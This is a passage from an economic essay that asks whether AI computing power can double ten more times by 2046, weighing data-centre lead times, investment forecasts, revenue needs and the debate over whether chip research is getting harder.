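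Larger sites are also planned on short schedules. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of a gigawatt of server capacity at about $44 billion. That is above the $10 billion to $30 billion range for which Epoch's table gives a lead time of two to three years. Yet GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that many of the sites Epoch tracks are designed to reach full capacity within two years, with timelines ranging from just over one year to about 3.6 years. Quartz (2026) reported that xAI was aiming to bring Colossus 2 to a gigawatt in 12 months.

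These build times understate the full lead times, because Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible. That leaves out the search for a site, the negotiations and the wait for any equipment ordered beforehand. Some of that equipment now takes longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in which large power transformers, which step down high-voltage electricity, took an average of 128 weeks to arrive. Developers respond by ordering before they have a customer. Chevron ordered seven gas turbines about two years before it signed a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from them. Ordering early shortens the customer's wait, but someone still has to risk the money in advance.

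The next few large data centres offer a rough test of whether growth is slowing. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026. Epoch listed no larger site until October 2027, and expected Meta's Hyperion to lead in January 2028 with 3.7 million. The increase from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would amount to a doubling about every ten months. Longer lead times could explain this apparent slowdown, but so could gaps in the data, since the tracker covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

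Nobody has built a leading-edge fab nearly as fast as Colossus was built, so if lead times restrain the boom, the delay will probably come from fabs. Participants in the discussion of Nesov's essay pointed out that AI chips used only 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced capacity in 2025, so AI companies could expand by taking over production from other customers. Once they have done that, they will have to wait for new fabs.

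### Forecasts of a slowdown have come too early

Analysts have been predicting a slowdown in AI spending for some time. Goldman Sachs reported in late 2025 that hyperscaler capital expenditure had grown 75% in a year, and that analysts expected growth to fall to 25% by the end of 2026. Goldman also noted that their consensus forecasts had been too low two years running. In January, Edwards (2026), in *The $600 billion wave of AI ‘capex’ growth boosting stocks*, reported new warnings that growth was about to slow.

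AI investment sped up instead of slowing. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts hyperscaler spending at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, an increase of 87%. Worldwide data-centre spending is also approaching $1 trillion a year sooner than forecasters quoted in Business Journal Daily's *AI boom will drive data center capital expenditures to $1.7T by 2030* had expected.

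Vanguard reports a current consensus forecast that hyperscaler spending will jump to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* projects that total AI capital expenditure will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1,636 billion in 2031, with yearly growth slowing from 32% to 4%. Part of that slowdown comes from Goldman's assumption that spending on compute grows 5% a year beyond the years its analysts had projected.

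Given this record, forecasts of the exact year of the plateau deserve little trust, but they could still be right that a plateau is coming. If hyperscaler spending kept growing by 87% a year, it would exceed $9 trillion in 2030, and in 2026 these companies were already on course to spend more on new assets than their operations bring in.

Epoch AI has published on both sides of the question. Its report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, appeared in the same year as the lead-time argument and found that investment could stay on trend until 2030. Its main evidence was that companies had already planned and budgeted for the next clusters up to 2028, and that AI developers' revenues would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if they kept doubling or tripling each year. The report is of little help for the years after 2030, when most of the ten doublings would have to take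 place.

Lenders have also been less cautious than the lead-time argument suggests. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, and lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped. They wanted protection, so Google and Broadcom, which both profit from the project, promised to cover part of the losses if payments stopped. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. But $50 billion is only about 5% of one year's AI capital expenditure, so the deal is weak evidence about whether lenders would keep up if labs needed trillions, as they might.

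### Ten doublings after the boom

AI growth could slow from its present pace and computing power could still double about every two years. In Nesov's original projection, spending never rises again and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, ten doublings take 20.6 years, close to the 20 years that two-year doublings require. This is a drastic slowdown only in comparison with growth by a factor of 3.55 a year, which would produce ten doublings in five and a half years.

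Nesov later allowed for some growth in spending, using the dot-com boom as a guide. The largest investment projects of 2000 cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. In 2025 a hyperscaler could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. From this comparison, Nesov and another participant in the discussion estimated that spending would grow about 10% a year and price-performance 40% a year between 2028 and 2045. At those rates, compute would grow by a factor of about 1.54 a year, doubling every 19 months and reaching ten doublings in 16 years.

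The other participant had reached almost the same rate from the supply side, by assuming that chip production would grow 30% a year and chip efficiency 20%. At 30% a year, production would multiply about 190-fold over twenty years, which is hard to believe, and the participant conceded that 20% for both was quite possible. Even then, computing power would multiply by 1.44 each year, slightly faster than doubling every two years.

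Nesov expects an uneven path, with a painful contraction in the early 2030s, when many AI companies go bankrupt or cease to matter, and then faster growth from a lower level. The table applies such paths to the world's total spending on AI compute. In every row, spending doubles between 2026 and 2031, roughly as in Goldman's baseline. Each entry is the number of doublings, from 2026 to 2046, in the amount of compute bought worldwide each year.

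| Spending after 2031 | Price-performance up 20% a year | Up 30% a year | Up 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 10% a year | 8.3 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Stays flat | 6.3 | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| Falls by half, then grows 10% a year | 7.3 | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| Falls by half, then stays flat | 5.3 | 7.6 | 9.7 |

Installed compute would gain roughly another 0.6 to 1.1 doublings as its growth slowed. A crash that permanently halved spending would reduce the total by one doubling. If price-performance improved by 30% a year instead of 40%, that would reduce the total by more than two.

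Lead times would also matter less. Under Epoch's rule, each tenfold rise in spending adds a year to the lead time. That rise takes about three years when spending grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, but 24 years when it grows by 10% a year.

This arithmetic is less reassuring if price-performance depends on spending, as it may. One participant in the discussion of Nesov's essay argued that chips keep improving only because companies spend ever more on research, so if chip sales stopped growing, research budgets would too, and efficiency gains could fall almost to zero. Nesov agreed that this would deepen the slowdown, but added that new chip technology takes many years to reach the market, so research paid for during the boom might still be making computation cheaper well into the 2030s. If instead price-performance improved by only 20% a year and spending stayed flat after 2031, annual purchases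 of compute would end nearly four doublings short of ten.

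## The case that computing pays for its own growth

Forecasts of a plateau start from how much companies and investors can afford, but that depends partly on how much money computing brings in. More compute lets AI do more paid work, and data-centre owners can spend part of the revenue on more compute. If this revenue is large enough, computing can finance its own growth.

The revenue growth needed to pay for more computing depends on how fast price-performance improves. If compute doubles every two years and price-performance improves by 30% a year, each doubling must raise buyers' revenue by about 18% for them to keep spending the same share of it on hardware. The figure is 39% if price-performance improves by 20% a year, and only 2% if it improves by 40%. Between 1995 and 2015, chipmakers managed with revenue growth of about 9% per doubling.

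### The loop in the GATE model

Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, turned the loop into a mathematical model of the world economy. A simulated year runs like this:

1. The economy spends part of its output on AI hardware and on research into better chips and software.
2. Hardware and software together determine "effective compute", which counts the operations available and gives each one more weight as software improves.
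3. Part of this compute trains AI models, and larger training runs raise the share of work tasks that AI can do. The rest runs the trained models as "digital workers" on those tasks.
4. Digital workers, human workers and ordinary capital produce output, some of which pays for the next round of investment.

The production function, the formula that turns these inputs into output, is with the default settings

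*Y* = *A* × *T*^0.65 × *K*^0.35

Here *Y* is output, *K* is ordinary capital such as machines and buildings, and *A* is a constant. *T* is the combined labour of people and AI across all tasks:

*T* = (∫ *T*ᵢ^*ρ* d*i*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = −0.65

*T*ᵢ is the labour that goes into task *i*. Because *ρ* is negative, tasks complement one another, so plenty of labour in one only partly makes up for a shortage in another. Suppose AI supplied unlimited labour in half of all tasks while ordinary capital stayed fixed. Output would double if people stayed in their old tasks, and roughly triple if they all moved to the tasks AI could not do. With unlimited AI labour in 90% of tasks, output would rise 10-fold if people stayed and 45-fold if they moved.

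Each year an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, AI hardware, chip research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner tries to maximise the benefit people get from consumption over the long run, discounting future benefits by 5% a year. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate each task.

Hardware costs more when the planner buys it quickly, because chip factories and their suppliers cannot expand at once. If *x* is the hardware added in a year as a share of the existing stock, these adjustment costs multiply its basic price by

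((1 + 2*x*)⁴ − 1) / 8*x*

In the model, 30% of hardware drops out of use each year, and replacing only that much costs 2.3 times the basic price. Doubling compute every two years requires adding hardware equal to about 71% of the existing stock each year, including replacements, at 5.9 times the basic price.

This penalty looks too severe for the present boom. The world tripled its stock of AI chips in 2025, which under the formula would cost at least 18 times the basic price, yet price-performance improved that year. The formula may fit better once AI companies need new fabs.

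At a 30% depreciation rate, half of the hardware is gone after about two years. That rate comes from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose 18,688 graphics chips lasted 2.8 years on average before they failed. Replacements installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer, so 30% may be too high.

### The $25 trillion result

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, the planner's best choice is to invest about $25 trillion in AI in 2025 alone. That is almost a quarter of world output and about 60 times what the hyperscalers spent that year.

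Computing could pay for its own growth mainly because the potential return is so large. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and much of that would be spent on AI instead if AI could do every task. At that rate, bringing full automation forward by six months would be worth roughly $25 trillion.

The result therefore depends on the assumption that enough compute will eventually automate everything. By default, this requires a training run about 60 billion times larger than the largest at the start of the simulation. The model also assumes that software can replace people in physical jobs without any spending on robots. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), gives this as a reason for the model's unrealistic predictions. The planner counts every benefit to humanity as a return, whereas a company earns only what its customers pay.

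Potlogea and Ho tried to lower their estimate of the initial investment by changing their assumptions. Cutting the apparent benefits of research to a tenth, to imitate companies that cannot capture the full value of their discoveries, barely changed the estimate. They then added a 50% chance that AI would never manage more than 30% of tasks, which reduced it from 24% of world output to about 15%, still many times actual spending. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, but say they cannot identify the main cause of the discrepancy.

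Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls the $25 trillion prediction dubious, because the costs are enormous and nobody knows the returns. Epoch AI also warns in the model's documentation that the outputs are not its own forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub asked for a clearer economic justification of some of the model's components. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

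The $25 trillion is therefore a poor guide to what investors will do. The growth results are more useful, because ten doublings need far less growth than the model predicts. If AI hardware kept a constant share of world output and price-performance improved 30% a year, output would have to grow about 9% a year. In the default simulation, growth can exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks. With uncertain investors, uncaptured research benefits and workers who cannot change tasks, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks. The case then depends on whether AI can do that many tasks, which the model assumes.

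### What the spending implies about growth

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Wachter and Wachter (2026) instead take the investment as given and ask how productive AI must be for that investment to break even.

The data cover Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, whose combined capital expenditure was $155 billion in 2022. Their actual and expected spending for 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, including an estimated $1,090 billion for 2027. In the model, demand for capital is proportional to productivity, so a company wants twice as much hardware if AI becomes twice as productive.

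Before the boom, the authors assume, the companies were only replacing what wore out, at 25% a year. Spending of $155 billion then implies a stock of $620 billion. If productivity jumps by a factor *m*, the companies have to replace a year's wear, expand the stock *m*-fold, and then replace wear on the larger stock for three years:

2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *m*)

The solution is *m* ≈ 2.7, but it depends on how fast hardware wears out. If hardware wore out at 15% a year, the same spending would imply a factor of only 2.2.

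The AI sector produced about 3% of output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as productive adds about 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, each with a 50% probability. The last column of the table extends their investment figures to 2046, on the assumption that price-performance improves by 30% a year. The lower figures in that column are for no more jumps after 2030, and the higher ones are for investment growing at 6.8% a year, the rate Wachter and Wachter expect on average.

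| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Extra growth by 2030 | AI share of output | Yearly investment after 2030 | Doublings in compute bought per year, 2026–2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5 points | 8% | $441 billion | 6.8–8.2 |
| One | 50% | 20 points | 19% | $1,186 billion | 8.2–9.6 |
| Two | 25% | 58 points | 39% | $3,192 billion | 9.7–11.1 |

Only the first row's growth figure comes from investment data. The 50% probability was chosen because it represents the greatest uncertainty, so the 58 points show what two more jumps would mean rather than anything investors have revealed.

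The investment column weakens the case that computing pays for its own growth. One jump in productivity justifies one expansion, after which companies only replace old hardware. Without another jump, yearly investment falls well below the $755 billion the five companies expected to spend in 2026. AI would have to keep becoming more productive for spending to keep rising.

Investors could also be wrong about the first jump. Wachter and Wachter say the buildout would then be the largest misallocation of capital in history, and they compare it with the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which telecoms companies built for demand that did not arrive in time. Companies would lose money on their data centres, share prices would fall, and some borrowers would miss interest payments or go bankrupt. Investment would then shrink, and some of the projected growth would not happen.

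Companies can overinvest even if they are right about the technology. If each expects to win most of the market, together they will build more than the market needs. When each company is treated as the only survivor, its own spending still implies a productivity jump, ranging from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. The first jump therefore looks less like a product of rivalry, but the calculation still assumes that each company judged its own prospects correctly.

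The favoured precedent is the American railways, which kept expanding until 1916 and lost most of their track only decades later. Much less AI hardware would survive a crash. If a quarter of the remaining hardware wears out each year, less than a third would still be working four years later.

### Acemoglu's estimate and the reply

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less from AI. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.7% over ten years. It multiplies the share of work that AI will profitably affect in that time, a little under 5%, by an average cost saving of about 15%.

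Wachter and Wachter say even their lowest scenario is an order of magnitude above such estimates. This exaggerates the gap, because higher productivity also attracts investment, which raises output further. Potlogea and Ho put Acemoglu's forecast for American output at less than 2% over ten years, which is still well below the lowest scenario's 5 points over seven years.

Potlogea and Ho reply to Acemoglu that AI adds workers as well as making existing work cheaper, and that companies can build chips much faster than the human population can grow. They take this argument from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who in 2023 reviewed the case for explosive growth, meaning growth in world output above 30% a year. Once AI can stand in for labour, the economy can expand its workforce and its capital together. If the larger workforce also produces more ideas, doubling both more than doubles output.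 Erdil and Besiroglu found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted.

The disagreement is mostly about how much work AI will be able to do. In GATE's own production function, unlimited AI labour in 5% of tasks would raise output by only 5% to 9%, because the other 95% would limit growth. The dramatic results begin at around 30% of tasks. Acemoglu's 5% rests on studies of what AI could do in about 2023, and newer models can do a good deal more. The 0.7% estimate therefore looks too low, but it is far from certain that AI will reach 30% of tasks.

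The AI industry could also become large while raising productivity only slightly. If a company replaces $100 of labour with $85 of AI, it gains $15 and the AI supplier collects $85. Worldwide, Acemoglu's 5% of work would be worth more than $5 trillion a year. AI would save about $0.8 trillion of that, and AI companies could earn some of the rest. Computing can therefore pay for itself for some time without visibly speeding up economic growth.

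### Whether the revenue is arriving

Anthropic has published detailed accounts as it prepares to sell shares on the stock market. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

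Whether Anthropic makes money depends on which expenses one counts. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Excluding these charges and stock-based pay, its operating profit was 15% of revenue, down from 19%.

Most of the far larger net loss has little to do with whether customers cover the cost of compute. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that loss was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements.

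They do on the adjusted figures. This is probably the best evidence so far that computing can pay for its own growth, but it comes from one company at a time of very fast growth. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's rivals, including OpenAI, have yet to make a profit.

Anthropic's margin shrank mainly because it bought compute at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its long-term contracts. Nolan notes that lower prices for new models and contract discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Customers bought enough extra usage to outweigh the cuts, and they must keep doing so for cheaper computation to bring in more money.

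Anthropic is betting that its sales will keep growing. It has committed to spending $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. About $70 billion of the commitment falls due within twelve months, slightly more than the company would take in over that period if its sales stopped growing.

### The revenue needed to repay the investment

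Suppose that a company buys $1 trillion of hardware and wants a return of 15% a year, the rate that Wachter and Wachter use. It can recover the money in equal yearly payments over the life of the hardware, just as a borrower repays a mortgage:

yearly payment = $1 trillion × 0.15 / (1 − 1.15^(−*L*))

*L* is the life of the hardware in years. The payments have to come out of the margin in the table, which is the share of revenue left after electricity, staff, research and all other costs.

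| Life of hardware | Yearly payment | Revenue needed at a 60% margin | At a 40% margin | At a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $438 billion | $730 billion | $1,095 billion | $2,190 billion |
| 4 years | $350 billion | $584 billion | $876 billion | $1,751 billion |
| 5 years | $298 billion | $497 billion | $746 billion | $1,492 billion |
| 6 years | $264 billion | $440 billion | $661 billion | $1,321 billion |

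At a 40% margin, $1 trillion of hardware with a five-year life needs about $750 billion of revenue a year. That is eleven times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter, or about 1.5% of workers' pay worldwide.

Only spending by final customers should count towards this total, since Anthropic's payments to a cloud company are one firm's cost and another's revenue. However, some hardware pays for itself by improving search results or advertising, and no company reports that income as AI revenue.

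Faster progress makes old hardware harder to pay off. If price-performance improves by 30% a year, owners of older chips have to cut their prices by about 23% a year to compete with new ones. To recover the same investment over five years, they would need to earn $440 billion after other costs in the first year, compared with $298 billion if prices held steady.

Companies also buy hardware every year. If they spend $1 trillion a year on hardware that lasts five years, and spread the cost of each purchase over its life, they will eventually be paying for five years' purchases at once, at a total cost of $1 trillion a year. At a 60% margin, this requires revenue of $2.5 trillion a year, or about 2% of present world output.

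The next table repeats the calculation for 2046 to show what ten doublings would require of AI's customers. It uses a five-year life, a 60% margin and a 15% return. It starts from annual spending of $1 trillion in 2026 and assumes that world output grows 3% a year, to about $215 trillion in today's dollars.

| Yearly gain in price-performance | Spending in 2046 | Revenue needed in 2046 | Share of world output |
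|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $27 trillion | $50 trillion | 23% |
| 30% | $5.4 trillion | $11 trillion | 5% |
| 41% | $1 trillion | $2.5 trillion | 1% |

At 41%, computing would barely have to pay for its own growth, because AI would need a smaller share of world output than today's rate of spending will soon require. At 30%, AI companies would have to earn the equivalent of more than a fifth of the world's current wages. That is about twice the value of all the work in Acemoglu's estimate, but it does not require explosive growth. At 20%, they would have to earn the equivalent of all current wages, which is hard to imagine unless AI does most of the world's work and the economy grows much faster than 3% a year.

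## The case that research effort is the limit

The revenue that AI companies would need in 2046 depends mostly on how fast researchers can improve price-performance. Over the past half-century, chip companies have kept up the pace of improvement only by putting more research into each doubling than into the one before, and they may not be able to continue.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same pace

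Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much more research each doubling takes. They began with an identity:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × research effort

Many models of economic growth treat research productivity as constant. In these models, a fixed number of researchers can improve a technology by the same percentage every year, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. The four economists tested this assumption on chips, crops, medicine and thousands of American companies.

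"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured the output of chip research by the number of transistors on a processor, which it assumed had doubled every two years since 1971. The paper gives this pace as 35% a year, not 41%, because it uses continuous compounding.

To measure research input, the economists added up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment worldwide, including Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also do research unrelated to chips, so the economists used patents to estimate how much of their research budgets to count.

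They then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If such a graduate earned $50,000, a budget of $1 billion counted as 20,000 researchers, even if the company spent half of it on laboratory equipment. The method also gives less weight to less talented researchers if companies pay them less.

Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the pace of doubling stayed about the same. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Better laboratory tools and discoveries borrowed from other fields cannot explain the decline, because they would have raised measured productivity.

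### The effort needed for ten more doublings

If productivity keeps falling at the same pace, chip companies can double transistor counts every two years until 2046 only by increasing their research effort nearly fourfold:

18^(20/43) ≈ 3.8

The exponent converts the 18-fold rise over 43 years to a rise over 20 years, the time ten more generations would take. Bloom and colleagues repeated their measurement with different rules for what counts as chip research, and the last column shows the same calculation for each result.

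| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity | Effort needed in 2046, relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's research, scaled by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors | 8 times | 4.8% | 2.6 times |
| The same, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11 times | 5.6% | 3.1 times |
| Baseline: all research by chip firms, and the chip-related part of conglomerates' research | 18 times | 6.8% | 3.8 times |
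| The baseline, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 26 times | 7.6% | 4.6 times |
| Intel alone | 347 times | 13.6% | 15 times |

The Intel figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth. In 1971 the company was a start-up that accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research. The other rows range from about 2.6 to 4.6 times.

This extrapolation treats the decline as something that happens with the passage of time. Bloom and colleagues suggest a different cause, based on a type of model that Charles Jones, one of the four, proposed in 1995. Progress itself uses up the easier improvements:

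growth rate of *A* = *α* × *A*^(−*β*) × *S*

Here *A* is the number of transistors on a chip, *S* is research effort and *α* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology advances. For chips, research productivity fell 7% a year while density grew 35%, so *β* is 7/35, or 0.2. Each doubling therefore makes the next about 15% harder (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15), and after ten doublings the next is four times as hard as the first (1,024^0.2 = 4).

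By this measure, research on chips is unusually rewarding. The same calculation gives a *β* of 3.4 for the American economy and between 2.5 and 7.2 for most of the crops in the study. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies increased their research so quickly. They probably did so because better chips are useful in so many other industries.

The model also implies that a shortage of researchers would slow progress gradually. Suppose research effort is now enough for a doubling every two years but stops growing. The next doubling would take a little over two years and each later one 15% longer than the last, so the tenth would take seven and a half years. Chipmakers would still complete six doublings by 2046.

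The table gives the results for different rates of growth in research effort. The last column is based on the assumptions that price-performance rises in step with transistor counts and that buyers make up any shortfall by spending more on hardware.

| Yearly growth in research effort | Doublings in 20 years | Years needed for ten doublings | Rise in hardware spending needed to reach ten by 2046 |
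|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.3 | 43 | 13 times |
| 1% | 6.7 | 36 | 10 times |
| 3.3% | 7.8 | 27 | 4.6 times |
| 4.3% | 8.3 | 25 | 3.2 times |
| 7.2% | 10 | 20 | None |

With no growth in effort at all, the annual hardware bill would have to reach about $13 trillion.

### Where the researchers and the money would come from

The world's research workforce has been growing at less than half the required 7% a year. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, 13.7% more than in 2014, or about 3.3% more each year. Spending on research grew faster, by about 4.5% a year after inflation. In the United States, Bloom and colleagues find that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year.

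If the world's research workforce keeps growing by 3.3% a year, it will almost double by 2046. The chip industry would then need roughly twice its present share of all researchers to quadruple its effort. Doubling that share would be difficult, but chip research is a small part of the world's research, so other fields would not have to shrink.

Money may be the harder part, because research budgets have to cover rising wages as well as extra people. *Eroom's law strikes again*, a post on the physics blog Soft Machines, points out that researchers' pay follows the growth of the whole economy rather than their own output. The wage series that Bloom and colleagues used rose from $48,450 in 1995 to $92,898 in 2015, or 3.3% a year. If that continued, quadrupling research effort by 2046 would require 7.7 times today's research budget, before adjusting for inflation.

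That is growth of 10.7% a year. If chip sales kept growing at their long-run rate of about 6%, research would take 2.4 times as large a share of revenue as it does now. To hold the share steady, the industry would have to raise its sales from $1.8 trillion to about $14 trillion, nearly 5% of gross world product. The research argument is therefore a version of Moore's worry that costs outrun revenue, applied to laboratories instead of factories.

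Jones's model also sets a limit that money cannot lift. Research effort can outgrow the population only while a rising share of people work in research, and that share cannot rise for ever. In the long run,

growth rate of the technology = growth rate of research effort ÷ *β*

If the number of researchers grew by only 1% a year, roughly the recent growth rate of the world's population, chip density would eventually grow by 5% a year and take 14 years to double. If the population stopped growing, progress would slow towards zero.

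This limit is real but distant, because only about one person in 900 works as a researcher and that share can keep rising for decades. The rate of doubling would also fall only slowly towards its long-run level. In the table above, if research effort grows by 1% a year from now on, computing power still doubles 6.7 times by 2046, whereas at the long-run rate it would double fewer than one and a half times. Slower population growth is therefore a much better argument against the thirty or forty doublings after these ten than against the ten themselves.

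### Whether exponential growth is the right yardstick

The economist Brad DeLong thinks the study sets an odd standard. In *Must-Read* (2017), he was responding to an earlier draft, which put the rise in research effort at 25-fold. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips some 32 million times as dense. DeLong saw nothing surprising in needing 25 times as many researchers to go from 32 million to 64 million times the original density as the first doubling had taken.

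Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) quantify this objection in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Chips were gaining about 1.16 million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. Over that period, each researcher became about 64,000 times more productive if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but 18 times less productive if it adds a fixed percentage. It is impossible to tell from the transistor data which definition is right.

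Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit and write that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is the relevant question here, because ten more doublings are exponential growth and would take the same number of researchers however an idea is defined. Guzey and colleagues agree that the definition does not matter when the question is whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. DeLong's objection therefore undermines the claim that researchers are running out of ideas, but does not change the fourfold requirement.

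### Which companies' research to count

The choice of companies matters more. Guzey and colleagues show how four assumptions could eliminate the 18-fold rise altogether:

- Counting only research related to semiconductors reduces it to 8-fold, as in the first row of the table of measurements.
- If half of that research now goes into products such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is 4-fold.
- If the most gifted engineers have left for software, so that the average chip researcher produces a quarter as many ideas, the rise disappears.
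- If large, ageing companies also make their researchers half as effective, chip ideas have become twice as easy to find.

Guzey and colleagues present this as an exercise and consider it extremely unlikely that the required effort stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone believes the world had no more researchers of equal quality working on Moore's law in 2005 than in 1975.

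The first two assumptions directly affect the forecast. If effort rose only 4-fold in 43 years, ten more doublings would need just 1.9 times today's effort, and the chip industry could reach that by keeping its present share of a research workforce that grows 3.3% a year. But the factor of two for solar cells and sensors is a guess. The patent adjustment may also go too far, since it counts 75% of Intel's research as relevant in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, and patents on circuit design often fall into other categories.

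If either of the other two assumptions explains why researchers achieve less, a company planning for 2046 would still have to hire more researchers unless it could win back the talent or cut the bureaucracy.

The blog Nintil counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, which do not design processors. This excluded Intel, which has by far the largest research budget in the data, and companies such as Broadcom and Analog Devices, which do little to shrink transistors. The remaining companies' combined research spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or 8.1-fold after dividing by wages.

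Nintil takes this as support for the lowest estimate in the paper, which is also 8-fold. But Nintil's estimate covers only 20 years and the paper's covers 43, so Nintil's implies that effort rose by 11% a year instead of 5%. If the next ten generations were like those in Nintil's 20 years, manufacturers and toolmakers would need eight times today's effort.

That is probably too high, because TSMC was a small company in 1995 and spent part of the period catching up with Intel. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production* that a narrow measure of research often starts from a low base and grows much faster than a broad one. They also consider comparing the two growth rates good only for rough estimates. In practice, they write, adding a measure of research often explains progress no better than leaving research out.

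The fourfold figure is therefore a central estimate with a wide margin. Anything from two to eight times is defensible.

### Other countries and other measures of ideas

Researchers have found similar declines outside the United States, though not specifically for chips. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from What's New Under the Sun, describes a study by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund that compared companies' sales growth with their research effort. The study found that research productivity fell about as fast in Germany as in the United States, and much faster in China.

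Evidence from Japan is weaker. Tsutomu Miyagawa and Takayuki Ishikawa found that between 1996 and 2015 research productivity rose in some Japanese manufacturing industries and fell in others. The overall decline was not statistically significant. Comparing whole manufacturing sectors, they found declines in Japan, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Results for information services were mixed, and in Germany that sector's research productivity rose.

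Two recent studies of American companies reach a different conclusion. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' average number of patents per unit of research has risen over 45 years. *The rising returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) found that research in American manufacturing has become more effective at raising a company's output. Rivals' research has become more effective too, so each innovation becomes obsolete sooner.

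Neither result reduces the requirement for chips by much. A chip company can file more patents for each doubling without making computing any cheaper. The point about rivalry may matter more, because if several manufacturers each paid to develop the same generation of chips, part of the 18-fold rise was duplication. But the industry's research effort kept rising even as the number of leading manufacturers fell.

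### Progress that transistor counts leave out

Engineers now get much of their progress from better packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one product, and from chips designed for a single purpose such as AI. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay for the OECD, Kressel accepts that transistors are approaching physical limits but considers fears of stagnating computing power premature. A study that counts only transistors leaves the gains from packaging and specialised chips out of its measure of what researchers achieve.

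This could make research look less productive than it is, though probably not by a factor of 18. What's New Under the Sun calculates that the share of chip research aimed at fitting more transistors on a chip would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015 to explain the whole decline.

Measuring computation per dollar avoids part of the problem. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that each doubling of total research on computer hardware has recently brought about five doublings of computation per dollar. At that rate, ten doublings require two doublings of total research, or four times as much. The transistor data give the same answer, since a *β* of 0.2 also means five doublings of output for each doubling of effort.

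Davidson and colleagues expect research to become less rewarding as engineers use up the easier improvements. In a related calculation about AI-driven research, they reduce their estimate by a third to account for this. With the same reduction here, each doubling of research would produce about 3.3 doublings of output, so ten more doublings of output would need eight times as much research.

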